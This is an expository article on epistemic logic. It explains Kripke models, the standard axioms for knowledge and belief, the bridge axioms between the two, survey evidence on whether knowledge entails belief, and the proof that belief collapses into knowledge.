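# Knowledge and Belief in Multi-Agent Epistemic Logic: Their Axioms, Their Consistency and Belief Revision

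## What do the knowledge and belief operators mean?

Epistemic logic is the part of philosophical logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Its formulas express claims such as "Ann knows that the card is blue" and "Bob believes that Ann knows it". Its axioms are general principles about such claims, for example that whatever a person knows is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the English philosopher Ralph Strode published a fully general system of such principles in 1387. The modern subject dates from G.H. von Wright's work in 1951 and took its present form from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Philosophers use the logic to examine the two concepts, but it now has uses in other fields too. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from distributed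 computing, where a process must know certain things before it can safely act, and from game theory, where players reason about each other's reasoning.

A logician who combines knowledge and belief in one logic has to decide how the two attitudes constrain each other. This is difficult because some natural principles together make false belief impossible. Since beliefs can be false, the logic also needs an account of how an agent should revise them.

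### Excluding possibilities

Hintikka explained knowledge and belief through the possibilities that they leave open. The chapter *Epistemic Logic* in the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* illustrates the idea with a crime. The suspects are the gardener, the butler and the cook, and a credible witness reports that the gardener was out of town. The investigators can now exclude every possibility in which the gardener did it. They do not know who the culprit is, but they know that it was the butler or the cook, because that is true in every remaining possibility.

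Belief works the same way, but with the possibilities that match how the person takes things to be. If an investigator is convinced that the butler did it, the butler is guilty in all of these possibilities, whether or not he actually did it. The possibilities that someone's knowledge leaves open always include the actual one, but those that match their beliefs may not.

*Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang 2023) quotes Hintikka's 1969 statement that to ascribe an attitude such as knowledge or belief to a person is to divide all possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that are incompatible with it. A "possible world" here is one way things might be, in as much detail as the problem needs. For a question about the colour of a card, three worlds can be enough. Hintikka came to dislike the phrase, calling it "a symptom of intellectual megalomania"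 in a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* reproduces, and preferred to speak of scenarios. His 1962 book used "model sets", which are only partial descriptions of worlds. The complete worlds of the now standard semantics go back to Saul Kripke.

### The language and its models

The language starts from atoms, which are simple statements such as "the card is red". Every atom is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas and a is an agent (anyone or anything that can know or believe), then the following are formulas too:

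- ¬φ, "not φ"
- φ ∧ ψ, "φ and ψ"
- K_a φ, "a knows that φ"
- B_a φ, "a believes that φ"

"Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations, and φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. The rules apply to their own results, so operators can be nested. For example, K_Ann B_Bob φ means that Ann knows that Bob believes φ. The formula ¬K_a ¬φ means that φ is possible as far as a knows.

A Kripke model gives these formulas their truth values. It consists of a non-empty set of worlds, a valuation that settles which atoms are true at which worlds, and two relations between worlds for each agent, R^K_a for knowledge and R^B_a for belief. When a relation holds from x to y, we can say that it leads from x to y, and draw it as an arrow. "Not" and "and" behave at each world as they do in ordinary logic. For the two operators the clauses are:

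- K_a φ is true at x if and only if φ is true at every y such that x R^K_a y.
- B_a φ is true at x if and only if φ is true at every y such that x R^B_a y.

The clauses provide a way to calculate what follows from a given state of information. They do not give the kind of analysis of knowledge that philosophers have usually wanted, since the relation is part of the model and the clauses do not mention justification or evidence. Aucher (2014) recalls in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* that, soon after Hintikka's book came out, the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda complained that its "K" matched none of the senses of "know" that philosophers had discussed.

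### The card example

Epistemic logic is often taught with card examples. *Playing cards with Hintikka* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi, 2005) introduces it through one, two and then three players holding cards, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* also begins with players called Ann and Bob. This section uses a simpler example with one card, which Ann and Bob both know is red, white or blue. The card is blue. Bob has seen it, but Ann has not, and she is convinced that it is red.

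The model has three worlds, r, w and b. The atom red is true at r, white at w and blue at b. The actual world is b. The relations are as follows.

| From world | Ann's knowledge leads to | Ann's belief leads to | Bob's knowledge and belief both lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | r, w, b | r | r |
| w | r, w, b | r | w |
| b (actual) | r, w, b | r | b |

B_Ann red is true at the actual world b, because Ann's belief relation leads from b only to r, where red is true. But red is false at b, so B_Ann red ∧ ¬red is true there, which means Ann has a false belief. K_Ann red is false at b because her knowledge relation also leads to w, where the card is not red. K_Ann blue is false because the same relation leads to r, where the card is not blue. All she knows about the colour is red ∨ white ∨ blue. Bob's relations lead from b only to b, so K_Bob blue and B_Bob blue are both true.

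Evaluating a formula about the other person's mind takes one more step. K_Ann (K_Bob red ∨ K_Bob white ∨ K_Bob blue) is true because Ann's knowledge relation leads to all three worlds, and at each of them Bob knows the colour that the card has there. So Ann knows that Bob knows the colour. But K_Ann K_Bob blue is false, since at r Bob knows that the card is red. B_Ann K_Bob red is true, so Ann is wrong about what Bob knows as well as about the card.

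K_Bob B_Ann red is also true, although we never stipulated that Bob knows what Ann thinks. The model has only three worlds, and Ann has the same belief in all of them, so nobody in the model can be unsure what she believes. To make Bob unsure, we would have to add worlds in which the card has the same colour but Ann's beliefs differ.

### Five axioms and three logics

The definition of a Kripke model puts no restrictions on the relations, and some choices give absurd results. If Ann's knowledge relation led from b only to r, she would "know" that a blue card is red. Logicians exclude such models by adopting axioms, and each of the usual axioms corresponds to a condition on the relation. In the table, □ stands for either K_a or B_a. (The K that names the first axiom has nothing to do with the knowledge operator.)

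| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | An agent who knows or believes "if φ then ψ", and also φ, knows or believes ψ | None |
| T | □φ → φ | What the agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world leads to itself |
| D | □φ → ¬□¬φ | The agent does not believe both φ and its negation | Serial: every world leads to some world |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | Positive introspection: an agent who knows or believes something knows or believes that it does | Transitive: if x leads to y and y to z, then x leads to z |
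| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | Negative introspection: an agent who does not know or believe something knows or believes that it does not | Euclidean: if x leads to y and to z, then y leads to z |

For any given set of worlds and relation on them, the axiom is true at every world under every valuation if and only if the relation meets the corresponding condition.

If x leads to itself, whatever is true at every world x leads to is also true at x, so T holds there. If x does not lead to itself, a valuation that makes p true everywhere except at x makes □p true and p false at x, so T fails. For 5, suppose □φ is false at x. Then x leads to some z where φ is false. If the relation is Euclidean, every y that x leads to also leads to z, so □φ is false at every such y and □¬□φ is true at x.

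Seriality keeps an agent's beliefs consistent. If no arrow of the belief relation leaves x, then every formula, even a contradiction, is trivially true at all the worlds to which x leads, because there are none, and so the agent believes everything at x. Axiom D excludes this case. Given axiom K, D is equivalent to ¬B_a ⊥, where ⊥ is any contradiction.

The most widely used logics add axioms to a shared base, which consists of the truths of propositional logic, axiom K, and two rules. Modus ponens allows the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, and necessitation makes □φ a theorem whenever φ is one.

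- S4 adds T and 4.
- S5 adds T and 5.
- KD45 adds D, 4 and 5.

The entry for S5 omits axiom 4 because it follows from the others, as the relations show. Suppose a relation is reflexive and Euclidean. If x leads to y, then y leads to x, because x also leads to itself. The relation is therefore symmetric. If y also leads to z, then x leads to z, because y leads to both x and z. The relation is therefore transitive. A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. It sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart, which is why many computer scientists and economists interpret S5 knowledge in terms of which situations an agent can distinguish.

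Ann's knowledge relation in the card example puts all three worlds in one group, and Bob's puts each world in a group by itself, so both satisfy S5. Ann's belief relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires. It is not reflexive, because world b does not lead to itself, and b is the world where she has a false belief. The main difference between belief and knowledge in this approach is that belief does not satisfy T.

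KD45 is fairly uncontroversial for belief, but there is much less agreement about the axioms for knowledge. Almost everyone accepts T. Hintikka accepted 4 but rejected 5, and others have disputed 4 too. Of the standard systems, S4 is closest to Hintikka's view of knowledge, whereas the computer scientists Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi paired S5 with KD45 in their 1995 textbook. The card model uses the same pairing, and in it Ann is in an odd position. Her knowledge leaves every colour open at every world, so she knows that she does not know that the card is red (K_Ann ¬K_Ann red). Yet she is convinced that it is red. Whether a coherent person could be in that state depends on the axioms that link the two operators.

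### Conviction and weak belief

The word "believes" covers at least two attitudes, and how odd Ann's state is depends on which one we mean. Aucher, following the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen, distinguishes them with a mathematical example. Someone who has checked many instances of a conjecture in arithmetic may think it is probably true. This is weak belief, which we can define as a subjective probability above one half. If she then finds a proof and checks it several times, she becomes certain. This is strong belief, or conviction, with probability 1. She may still be wrong, because the proof may contain a mistake she missed.

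The two attitudes obey different laws, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961) shows. Suppose a fair lottery has three tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 2/3 probability of losing, so a sensible person weakly believes, of each ticket, that it will lose. But the probability that tickets 1 and 2 both lose is only 1/3, and the probability that all three lose is 0. If weakly believing two things always meant weakly believing their conjunction, this person would have to weakly believe that no ticket wins while being certain that one does.

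The paradox disappears once we distinguish weak belief from conviction. Our ticket-holder is certain that some ticket will win, but is not certain of any particular ticket that it will lose. Unlike weak belief, conviction obeys the rule for conjunctions, (Bφ ∧ Bψ) → B(φ ∧ ψ), because if two propositions each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. The rule also holds for the operator B_a in every Kripke model, whatever the belief relation looks like, because if φ and ψ are both true at every world to which the relation leads, so is φ ∧ ψ. B_a is therefore a poor fit for weak belief, and "believes" in what follows means full conviction, which may be false.

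Even probability 1 does not perfectly match conviction when there is a continuum of possibilities. If someone draws a number at random between 0 and 1, each number has probability 1 of not coming up, although some number must come up. The problem does not arise with three cards, or with any finite number of worlds.

### Logical omniscience

A second feature of Kripke models, harder to accept, is that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. If ψ follows logically from φ, then φ → ψ is a theorem. By necessitation, K_a(φ → ψ) is a theorem as well, and axiom K then gives K_a φ → K_a ψ. Necessitation alone also implies that agents know every theorem. The same holds for belief. Real people can know the axioms of a mathematical theory without knowing all that follows from them. Aucher points out that the assumption is also awkward in applications such as computer security, where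 we may want to ask whether an attacker can factor a large number, because a logically omniscient attacker always can.

Hintikka noticed the discrepancy in 1962 and admitted that, in the ordinary sense of "know", a person may fail to see that one thing entails another. Some logicians have since added "impossible worlds", where the laws of logic fail, to the worlds that an agent cannot rule out. Others count something as explicit knowledge only if the agent is also aware of it. The *Epistemic Logic* chapter takes a simpler approach and reads K_a and B_a as operators for implicit knowledge and belief, which include everything that the agent's information or convictions entail, whether or not the agent has noticed.

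On that reading, the idealisation is tolerable for most questions about how knowledge and belief are related, but it makes inconsistency more serious. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a logically omniscient agent with one contradictory belief believes every formula.

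## Which axioms tie an agent's beliefs to its knowledge?

S5 governs only knowledge and KD45 only belief, so an agent can satisfy both and still believe something it knows to be false. Suppose we change one arrow in the card model, so that Bob's belief relation leads from b to r instead of from b to b. Bob's knowledge still satisfies S5, because every world is still in a group by itself. His belief still satisfies KD45, because each world leads to exactly one world, and that world leads to itself. But at b Bob now knows that the card is blue and believes that it is red. His beliefs are consistent with one another but contradict what he knows, and only an axiom that contains both operators can rule that out.

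### Hintikka's two bridge axioms

Logicians often call axioms that link the two operators bridge axioms. Hintikka put forward two of them in 1962. With a single agent in view we can drop the subscripts:

- Kφ → Bφ, the entailment property: an agent believes whatever it knows.
- Bφ → KBφ, privileged access: an agent that believes something knows that it believes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hintikka endorsed both axioms, and that he found a commitment to the entailment property in Plato's *Theaetetus*, the dialogue that considers whether knowledge is true belief plus an account. The argument for the other axiom, Bφ → KBφ, as Aucher puts it, is that agents have special access to their own convictions but not to the rest of the world. This axiom is more demanding than positive introspection for belief, Bφ → BBφ, because it requires the agent to believe φ in every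 world that its knowledge leaves open, not only in the worlds that match its convictions.

With axiom D, the entailment property gives a short proof that beliefs cannot conflict with knowledge:

1. Kφ → Bφ (entailment property)
2. Bφ → ¬B¬φ (axiom D)
3. Kφ → ¬B¬φ (from 1 and 2)

An agent never believes the negation of something it knows. This is the basic sense in which beliefs stay consistent with knowledge, and it rules out the altered Bob, who satisfies D but violates the entailment property. The proof also requires D, because without it an agent could know that the card is blue, believe that it is blue, and believe that it is not.

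The result extends from single propositions to everything the agent knows and believes taken together. The agent believes everything it knows, believes the conjunction of any two things it believes, and never believes a contradiction, so its knowledge and beliefs cannot together entail a contradiction. It can still have false beliefs, as long as it does not know that they are false.

Line 3 is equivalent to B¬φ → ¬Kφ, so an agent who is convinced that φ is false does not know φ. Suppose Ann is convinced that the card is not blue. Even if a reliable friend tells her that it is blue, she does not know this as long as she keeps her conviction.

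Line 3, Kφ → ¬B¬φ, is weaker than the entailment property, Kφ → Bφ. Line 3 is valid exactly when, from every world, at least one world is reachable by both the knowledge relation and the belief relation. The entailment property is valid only when, from every world, all worlds reachable by the belief relation are also reachable by the knowledge relation. A philosopher who rejected the entailment property could therefore still adopt line 3 as a separate axiom.

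### The system of Kraus and Lehmann

The computer scientists Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann included both bridge axioms in the formal system of *Knowledge, Belief and Time* (1988). Aucher describes the 1986 version of their work as the first logical framework to combine operators for knowledge and belief. The full system also covers common knowledge, common belief and time, but the part about a single agent at a single moment uses four conditions.

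| Condition on the agent's relations | What it makes valid |
|---|---|
| R^K is an equivalence relation | S5 for knowledge |
| From every world, R^B leads to some world | D for belief |
| If R^B leads from x to y, so does R^K | Kφ → Bφ |
| If R^K leads from x to y, then R^B leads from x and from y to the same worlds | Bφ → KBφ |

The arguments for S5 and D are the ones given for each operator separately. For the entailment property, suppose Kφ is true at x and R^B leads from x to y. By the third condition, R^K also leads from x to y, so φ is true at y. Since this holds for every such y, Bφ is true at x. If the condition failed, R^B but not R^K would lead from x to some y. We could then make an atom p true everywhere except at y, so Kp would be true at x and Bp false.

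To prove privileged access, suppose that Bφ is true at x and that R^K leads from x to y. The belief relation leads from y to the same worlds as from x, and φ is true at all of them, so Bφ is true at y. This holds for every y that R^K leads to from x, so KBφ is true at x.

In a model that meets all four conditions, the worlds fall into cells, which are groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Each cell contains a non-empty set of worlds that match the agent's beliefs. The agent knows what is true throughout the cell and believes what is true throughout this set. Beliefs can therefore go beyond knowledge by excluding more worlds, and the agent has false beliefs when the actual world is in the cell but outside the set.

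Kraus and Lehmann did not have to assume positive or negative introspection for belief, because both follow from their other axioms. If the agent believes φ, privileged access gives KBφ, and the entailment property, applied to Bφ, gives BBφ, which proves axiom 4. For axiom 5, suppose that the agent does not believe φ. Then it does not know Bφ, because whatever is known is true, and negative introspection for knowledge gives K¬KBφ. Since Bφ and KBφ are provably equivalent, K¬Bφ follows, and the entailment property gives B¬Bφ.

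1. KBφ is false, since by axiom T the agent could only know that it believes φ if it did.
2. By negative introspection for knowledge, the agent knows that KBφ is false: K¬KBφ.
3. By privileged access, whoever believes φ also knows that they do. The agent knows this theorem, and can infer from the falsity of KBφ that it does not believe φ: K¬Bφ.
4. By the entailment property, B¬Bφ.

Together with D, this makes KD45 the logic of belief. Step 2 relies on negative introspection for knowledge, which many philosophers reject. But Aucher points out that the principle reached at step 3, ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ, also follows without it if we assume KD45 for belief from the start. In KD45, ¬Bφ is equivalent to B¬Bφ. By privileged access, B¬Bφ implies KB¬Bφ, and replacing B¬Bφ with ¬Bφ gives K¬Bφ. Agents can therefore know what they do not believe even in a logic with a weaker notion of knowledge.

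The card example, in its original form, meets all the conditions. Ann has one cell, containing r, w and b, and only r is compatible with her beliefs. Each of Bob's three cells contains a single world, which must be compatible with his beliefs there, so he believes exactly what he knows. Ann believes that the card is red, white or blue because she knows it. She also believes that it is red, and since she believes this at every world in her cell, she knows that she believes it. If the actual world were r instead of b, her belief would be true but still not knowledge, since she could not exclude w and b.

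The axioms hold in this model, where Ann has a false belief, so they do not entail that all beliefs are true. They also do not entail positive certainty, Bφ → BKφ, the principle that anyone who believes something believes that they know it. Ann believes that the card is red, but at r, the only world that matches her beliefs, she does not know that it is red. So B red is true and BK red is false, which is what made her position odd when we first described the model. Kraus and Lehmann left out positive certainty because they had seen that adding it would make belief and knowledge coincide.

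They also proved that their axioms are complete, which means that every formula true at all worlds in all models of this kind has a proof from the axioms. Because the axioms also hold in all these models, a formula is provable exactly when it is true at all worlds in all of them. However, failing to find a proof does not show that none exists, and there are infinitely many models to check. Kraus and Lehmann therefore supplied a decision procedure, a method that always ends with a correct yes or no on whether a formula is provable.

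Such procedures usually work by testing satisfiability. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues explain that a formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world in some model, and valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. To test Kp → ¬B¬p, we can try to build a model in which it fails, with Kp and B¬p both true at some world x. The belief relation must lead from x to some world y where p is false. But the knowledge relation must also lead from x to y, so p must be true there. No such model exists, so the formula is valid. The same test on Bp → p produces a counterexample, such as the card model. For arbitrary formulas, the time Kraus and Lehmann's procedure takes grows at most exponentially with the length of the formula. This can make it impractical for long formulas, though in principle it can decide every formula.

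### Does knowledge require belief?

Everything so far depends on Kφ → Bφ, which not everyone accepts. Some logicians find it unsuitable for the applications they have in mind. Aucher cites Frans Voorbraak, whose notion of "objective knowledge" can apply to a thermostat or a television receiver. Such devices carry information, but we need not suppose that they are convinced of it. An older objection, about people, came from the remark "I don't believe it, I know it", which the philosopher H.A. Prichard and others took as a sign that knowledge and belief exclude each other. Few now find this persuasive. Rose and Schaffer (2012) observe in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* that someone can equally say "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it", even though having all of the money does not exclude having some.

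The best-known counterexample to Kφ → Bφ is Colin Radford's (1966). A student called Jean is sure that he knows no English history. He is asked for the dates of various events, including the death of Queen Elizabeth, and gives many correct answers while feeling that he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it. In the logic, Jean's belief relation would lead to worlds where she died in some other year, although his knowledge excludes them. The case does not contradict the weaker principle Kφ → ¬B¬φ, because Jean has no conviction about the year and so does not believe that she died in a different one.

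Most defenders of the entailment property replied that Jean does not know the date either. David Armstrong thought the case too unclear to test any analysis. He also suggested that such a student might believe both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not. In epistemic logic, this would keep Kφ → Bφ but require giving up axiom D, which says that an agent's beliefs are consistent.

The disagreement was partly about what ordinary speakers would say, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, surveyed them using five stories. In one, a version of Radford's case, Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death, panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes "1603" as what she takes to be a guess. Passers-by on the campus of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each read one story and were asked either whether the character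 *knew* the relevant fact or whether the character *believed* it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Story | The fact in question | Yes to "know" | Yes to "believe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfident examinee | Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Absent-minded driver, heading for a bridge he has read is closed | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Prejudiced professor, who accepts the evidence for her athletes' ability but treats them as less able | The athletes are as capable as her other students | 63% | 23% |
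| Frightened film-watcher, who shouts when a friend turns on a tap | Only water will come out | 83% | 30% |
| Self-deceived husband, who explains away the signs of an affair | His wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The gap was statistically significant for the examinee, the professor and the film-watcher, but not for the other two. Since different people answered the two questions, the survey could not directly show that anyone attributed knowledge and denied belief. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the readers of Kate's story must have been disposed to do so. When the researchers asked another 40 people directly whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes.

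Two controls are evidence against the idea that people avoid "believes" only because "knows" is the stronger and more informative word. In a story about a man who watches a tree fall, nearly everyone was willing to attribute belief as well as knowledge. And when Kate wrote the wrong year, 1613, which ruled out knowledge, only 27% thought she believed it. A third control gave a less clear result. When asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% answered yes, about twice as many as for "believe". Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some readers took "think" to mean something like "guess". In a separate run by the philosopher Mark Phelan, the figure was 50%.

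The paper explains the pattern using Gilbert Ryle's view that "know" refers to a capacity and "believe" to a tendency. Kate has the capacity because she has the date stored and can produce it, but she does not consistently rely on it. On this account, all five characters clearly know, but it is indeterminate whether they believe. The paper does not claim that its survey refutes the entailment property. It calls on defenders of the property to argue for it instead of treating it as obvious until someone finds a perfect counterexample.

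Rose and Schaffer replied that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. She lacks an *occurrent* belief, a thought that she consciously endorses, but she still has a *dispositional* belief, in the sense that the information is available to her mind. Knowledge could not require occurrent belief, because people know that 7 + 5 = 12 when they are asleep. Rose and Schaffer argue that Kate has the disposition even though she cannot answer the question with confidence, because her panic masks it. They compare her to a glass in careful packaging, which is still fragile even though the packaging keeps it from breaking when struck.

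They then repeated the experiment, this time putting both questions to each participant. With the original wording they confirmed the earlier finding, but it changed when they steered readers towards the dispositional sense. They did this in two ways. One was to ask whether Kate "still believed", with a note explaining that a date stored in her memory counted as believed, whether or not she could recall it at that moment. The other left the question about Kate as it was, but added a classmate, Dave, who had studied with her and slept through the exam, and first asked whether Dave believed the date. (83% thought he did.)

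| Version | Participants | Both knowledge and belief | Knowledge without belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinee, original wording | 35 | 29% | 51% |
| Examinee, explained question | 46 | 61% | 20% |
| Examinee, sleeping classmate | 53 | 47% | 19% |
| Film-watcher, explained question | 40 | 63% | 18% |
| Film-watcher, sleeping friend | 37 | 54% | 24% |

In a further version, which asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, 55% of participants attributed both knowledge and belief. The sleeper versions are stronger evidence, because their question about Kate or the film-watcher used the plain word "believe". Rose and Schaffer acknowledge that participants given the explained question may just have followed a stipulated definition. In every version, about a fifth of participants attributed knowledge without belief, so the new data support the entailment property as the more common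 view, but not as one that every competent speaker accepts.

Rose and Schaffer did not think that the prejudiced professor's belief was merely masked, so they needed a different explanation for her case. They suspected that readers attribute knowledge more freely to someone they want to blame. To test this, they wrote a story about a harmlessly absent-minded professor who thinks it is Saturday but goes through her usual Wednesday routine. Among readers, 62% attributed knowledge without belief to the prejudiced professor, and 28% did so to the absent-minded one. But the stories differ in more than blame. The prejudiced professor has excellent evidence for the truth and sincerely affirms it, while the absent-minded one has a broken phone that shows the wrong day, and affirms a falsehood. That alone could explain why fewer people thought the absent-minded professor knew. Rose and Schaffer allow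 that, if the effect of blame turns out not to be a bias, the prejudiced professor may be a new kind of counterexample.

Much of the dispute is about which attitude to call "belief". Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel require roughly that the information be stored and available for *knowledge*, so if that is also enough for belief, knowledge entails belief. Baumann (2019), in *Knowledge Requires Belief*, distinguishes belief as such from the belief that is necessary for knowledge, which often differ in their degree of conviction, and argues that knowledge entails only the second. This matters for a logic in which B stands for full conviction, because Kate has nothing she would recognise as a conviction.

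Reading B dispositionally protects Kφ → Bφ, but it makes Hintikka's other axiom, Bφ → KBφ, harder to defend. If Kate believes that Elizabeth died in 1603, she does not seem to know that she believes it, because she takes herself to be guessing. Rose and Schaffer asked 33 participants whether Kate thought that she believed it, and 25 answered no. A defender of the axiom can read K dispositionally too, and say that once Kate calms down, she will be able to tell that she had the date in mind all along. The self-deceived husband is harder to explain this way. Two thirds of those asked said he believed that his wife was cheating, yet he would vehemently deny believing it.

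## Why can plausible axioms make belief collapse into knowledge?

Kraus and Lehmann left positive certainty, Bφ → BKφ, out of their system, although it is hard to deny when B stands for full conviction. If we ask someone who is convinced that the card is red whether she knows its colour, she will say yes. Lamarre and Shoham, who adopted the principle in 1994, remarked that what an agent is certain of looks to that agent like knowledge. But if we add positive certainty to the other axioms, nobody can have a false belief. According to Halpern's *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), this argument seems to originate with Wolfgang Lenzen in 1978. Halpern treats it as an attack on S5 as a logic of knowledge.

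### The proof

Axiom D for belief, axiom 5 for knowledge, the entailment property and positive certainty are together enough to make belief collapse into knowledge. Each has to hold for every formula, including formulas about what the agent itself knows.

1. ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ (axiom 5)
2. K¬Kφ → B¬Kφ (entailment property, applied to ¬Kφ)
3. BKφ → ¬B¬Kφ (axiom D, applied to Kφ)
4. B¬Kφ → ¬BKφ (from 3, by contraposition)
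5. ¬Kφ → ¬BKφ (from 1, 2 and 4)
6. BKφ → Kφ (from 5, by contraposition)
7. Bφ → BKφ (positive certainty)
8. Bφ → Kφ (from 7 and 6)

By line 6, anyone who believes that they know something knows it. By line 8, anyone who believes something knows it. The entailment property gives the converse of line 8, so knowledge and belief are equivalent, and by axiom T every belief is true. Apart from the four principles, the proof uses only propositional logic. It needs neither axiom K nor necessitation, so the result does not depend on logical omniscience.

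Suppose that all four principles hold for Ann, who is convinced that the card is red when it is blue.

- She does not know that the card is red, because it is not.
- By axiom 5, she knows that she does not know it: K¬K red.
- By the entailment property, she is certain that she does not know it: B¬K red.
- By positive certainty, she is certain that she does know it: BK red.

Axiom D rules out the last two together, so a logic with all four principles cannot represent Ann's case. The original card model can represent it only because BK red is false there, so positive certainty fails.

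Positive certainty is valid when, if the belief relation leads from x to y and the knowledge relation from y to z, the belief relation also leads from x to z. Suppose knowledge satisfies S5, so the knowledge relation divides the worlds into cells. By axiom D, the belief relation leads from x to some world y, and by the entailment property y is in the same cell as x. The knowledge relation leads from y to every world in the cell, so by positive certainty the belief relation leads from x to all of them. The agent's beliefs therefore exclude only worlds that its knowledge also excludes, so belief collapses completely into knowledge.

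### Four small models

Aucher credits van der Hoek (1993), in *Systems for Knowledge and Belief*, with proving that the collapse requires all four principles, since any smaller selection has a model in which belief and knowledge differ. Models with two worlds are enough to show this. Suppose that Ann has ruled out white, so that only r and b remain, and that the card is blue.

| Principle left out | Knowledge leads from r to | Knowledge leads from b to | Belief leads from r to | Belief leads from b to |
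|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive certainty | r, b | r, b | r | r |
| Axiom 5 for knowledge | r | r, b | r | r |
| Entailment property | r | b | r | r |
| Axiom D for belief | r, b | r, b | nowhere | nowhere |

In every row, B red is true and K red is false at b, so line 8 fails. The other three principles hold in every row.

Without positive certainty, we have the card model again, but with the white world removed. Without axiom 5, Ann's knowledge depends on which world is actual. At r she knows that the card is red. At b she does not know this, but she cannot rule out that she is at r. She is still convinced at b that she knows the colour, and nothing she knows rules this out. The knowledge relation is reflexive and transitive, so S4 still holds, but it is not Euclidean, because b leads to both r and b while r does not lead to b.

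Without the entailment property, Ann is like the altered Bob, who knew that the card was blue and believed that it was red. Without axiom D, Ann's belief relation reaches no worlds, so she believes everything.

The models also show that the proof needs D and the entailment property only for the weaker principle Kφ → ¬B¬φ, which they jointly imply. Applied to ¬Kφ, this principle gives K¬Kφ → ¬BKφ, which leads directly from line 1 to line 5. Axiom 5, positive certainty and Kφ → ¬B¬φ are therefore enough to produce the collapse. A philosopher who gives up Kφ → Bφ because of cases like Radford's still faces the collapse if they keep the weaker principle for all formulas.

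### Giving up positive certainty

Moses and Shoham (1993) and Friedman and Halpern (1994) also did without positive certainty, as Kraus and Lehmann had. The resulting logic is simple and allows false beliefs. But lines 1 to 6 do not use positive certainty, so BKφ → Kφ remains a theorem. Logicians call it the Paradox of the Perfect Believer. With axiom T it gives BKφ → φ. Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, named this formula for the arrogance of treating a belief that one knows something as a guarantee of its truth. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a mathematician believes that she knows the conjecture, BKφ → φ lets us conclude that it is true, which nobody would accept as a proof.

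The theorem holds because, in these logics, people who are convinced of something without knowing it are also convinced that they do not know it (lines 1 and 2). For example, if Ann is convinced that the card is red but does not know that it is, she is also convinced that she does not know.

Weakening positive certainty does not prevent the collapse. Lenzen (1979), in *Epistemologische Betrachtungen zu [S4, S5]*, compared three versions. Under the strongest, someone who is convinced of φ is convinced that they know φ. Under the next, they think it likelier than not that they know φ. Under the weakest, Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, they are not convinced that they do *not* know φ. Lenzen found the first plausible, the second closer to ordinary usage, and the third beyond question. Yet even the third produces the collapse. Lines 1 and 2 give ¬Kφ → B¬Kφ, and the contrapositive of the third version gives B¬Kφ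 → ¬Bφ, so whoever does not know φ does not believe it. To keep S5 and the entailment property without the collapse, we have to accept that a person can be fully convinced of something and also fully convinced that they do not know it.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what K and B stand for. Halpern takes an agent to know what is true in every world consistent with the information it has received, and to believe what is true throughout a set of worlds to which it gives probability 1. In the earlier example, the person who draws the random number can reasonably be certain that it is not exactly 0.5 and also certain that she does not know this, since her information leaves 0.5 open. Moses and Shoham read belief in φ as knowledge that φ follows from some fixed assumption. If Ann believes that the card is red on the assumption that her informant is honest, she can admit that she does not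 know it is red. Positive certainty is false on both readings. It is plausible for everyday conviction, where people do not keep track of the assumptions they rely on.

Assumptions about common belief can also make belief collapse into knowledge. A group commonly believes φ if everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone does, and so on. Bonanno and Nehring (2000), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief*, start from axioms like those of Kraus and Lehmann, without positive certainty, and add three assumptions. The first is common knowledge that nobody believes something is commonly believed unless they know that it is. The second is common knowledge that whatever the group commonly believes is true. The third rules out a kind of open disagreement, in which the agents commonly believe that they lack common belief in the correctness of each other's beliefs. Under all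 three, each agent's beliefs collapse into that agent's knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring suggest that the second is the least plausible.

### Giving up negative introspection for knowledge

Lenzen, and later Lamarre and Shoham, drew the opposite conclusion and dropped axiom 5. The case against it rests on examples of mistaken belief. Lenzen points out that when Columbus reached the West Indies, he did not know that he was in India, because he was not there. By axiom 5, he knew that he did not know it. But Columbus was convinced that he had reached India, so we can hardly expect him to have known that he did not know it. In Aucher's example, a professor is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, and it would be strange to say she knows that she does not. Misperception and deception often produce such cases.

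The contrapositive of axiom 5 also shows what is wrong with it. Wiśniewski notes that the axiom is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, which means that if, for all the agent knows, it knows φ, then it does know φ. For all Columbus knew, he knew that he was in India. The axiom then implies that he did know it, and therefore that he was in India, which is false.

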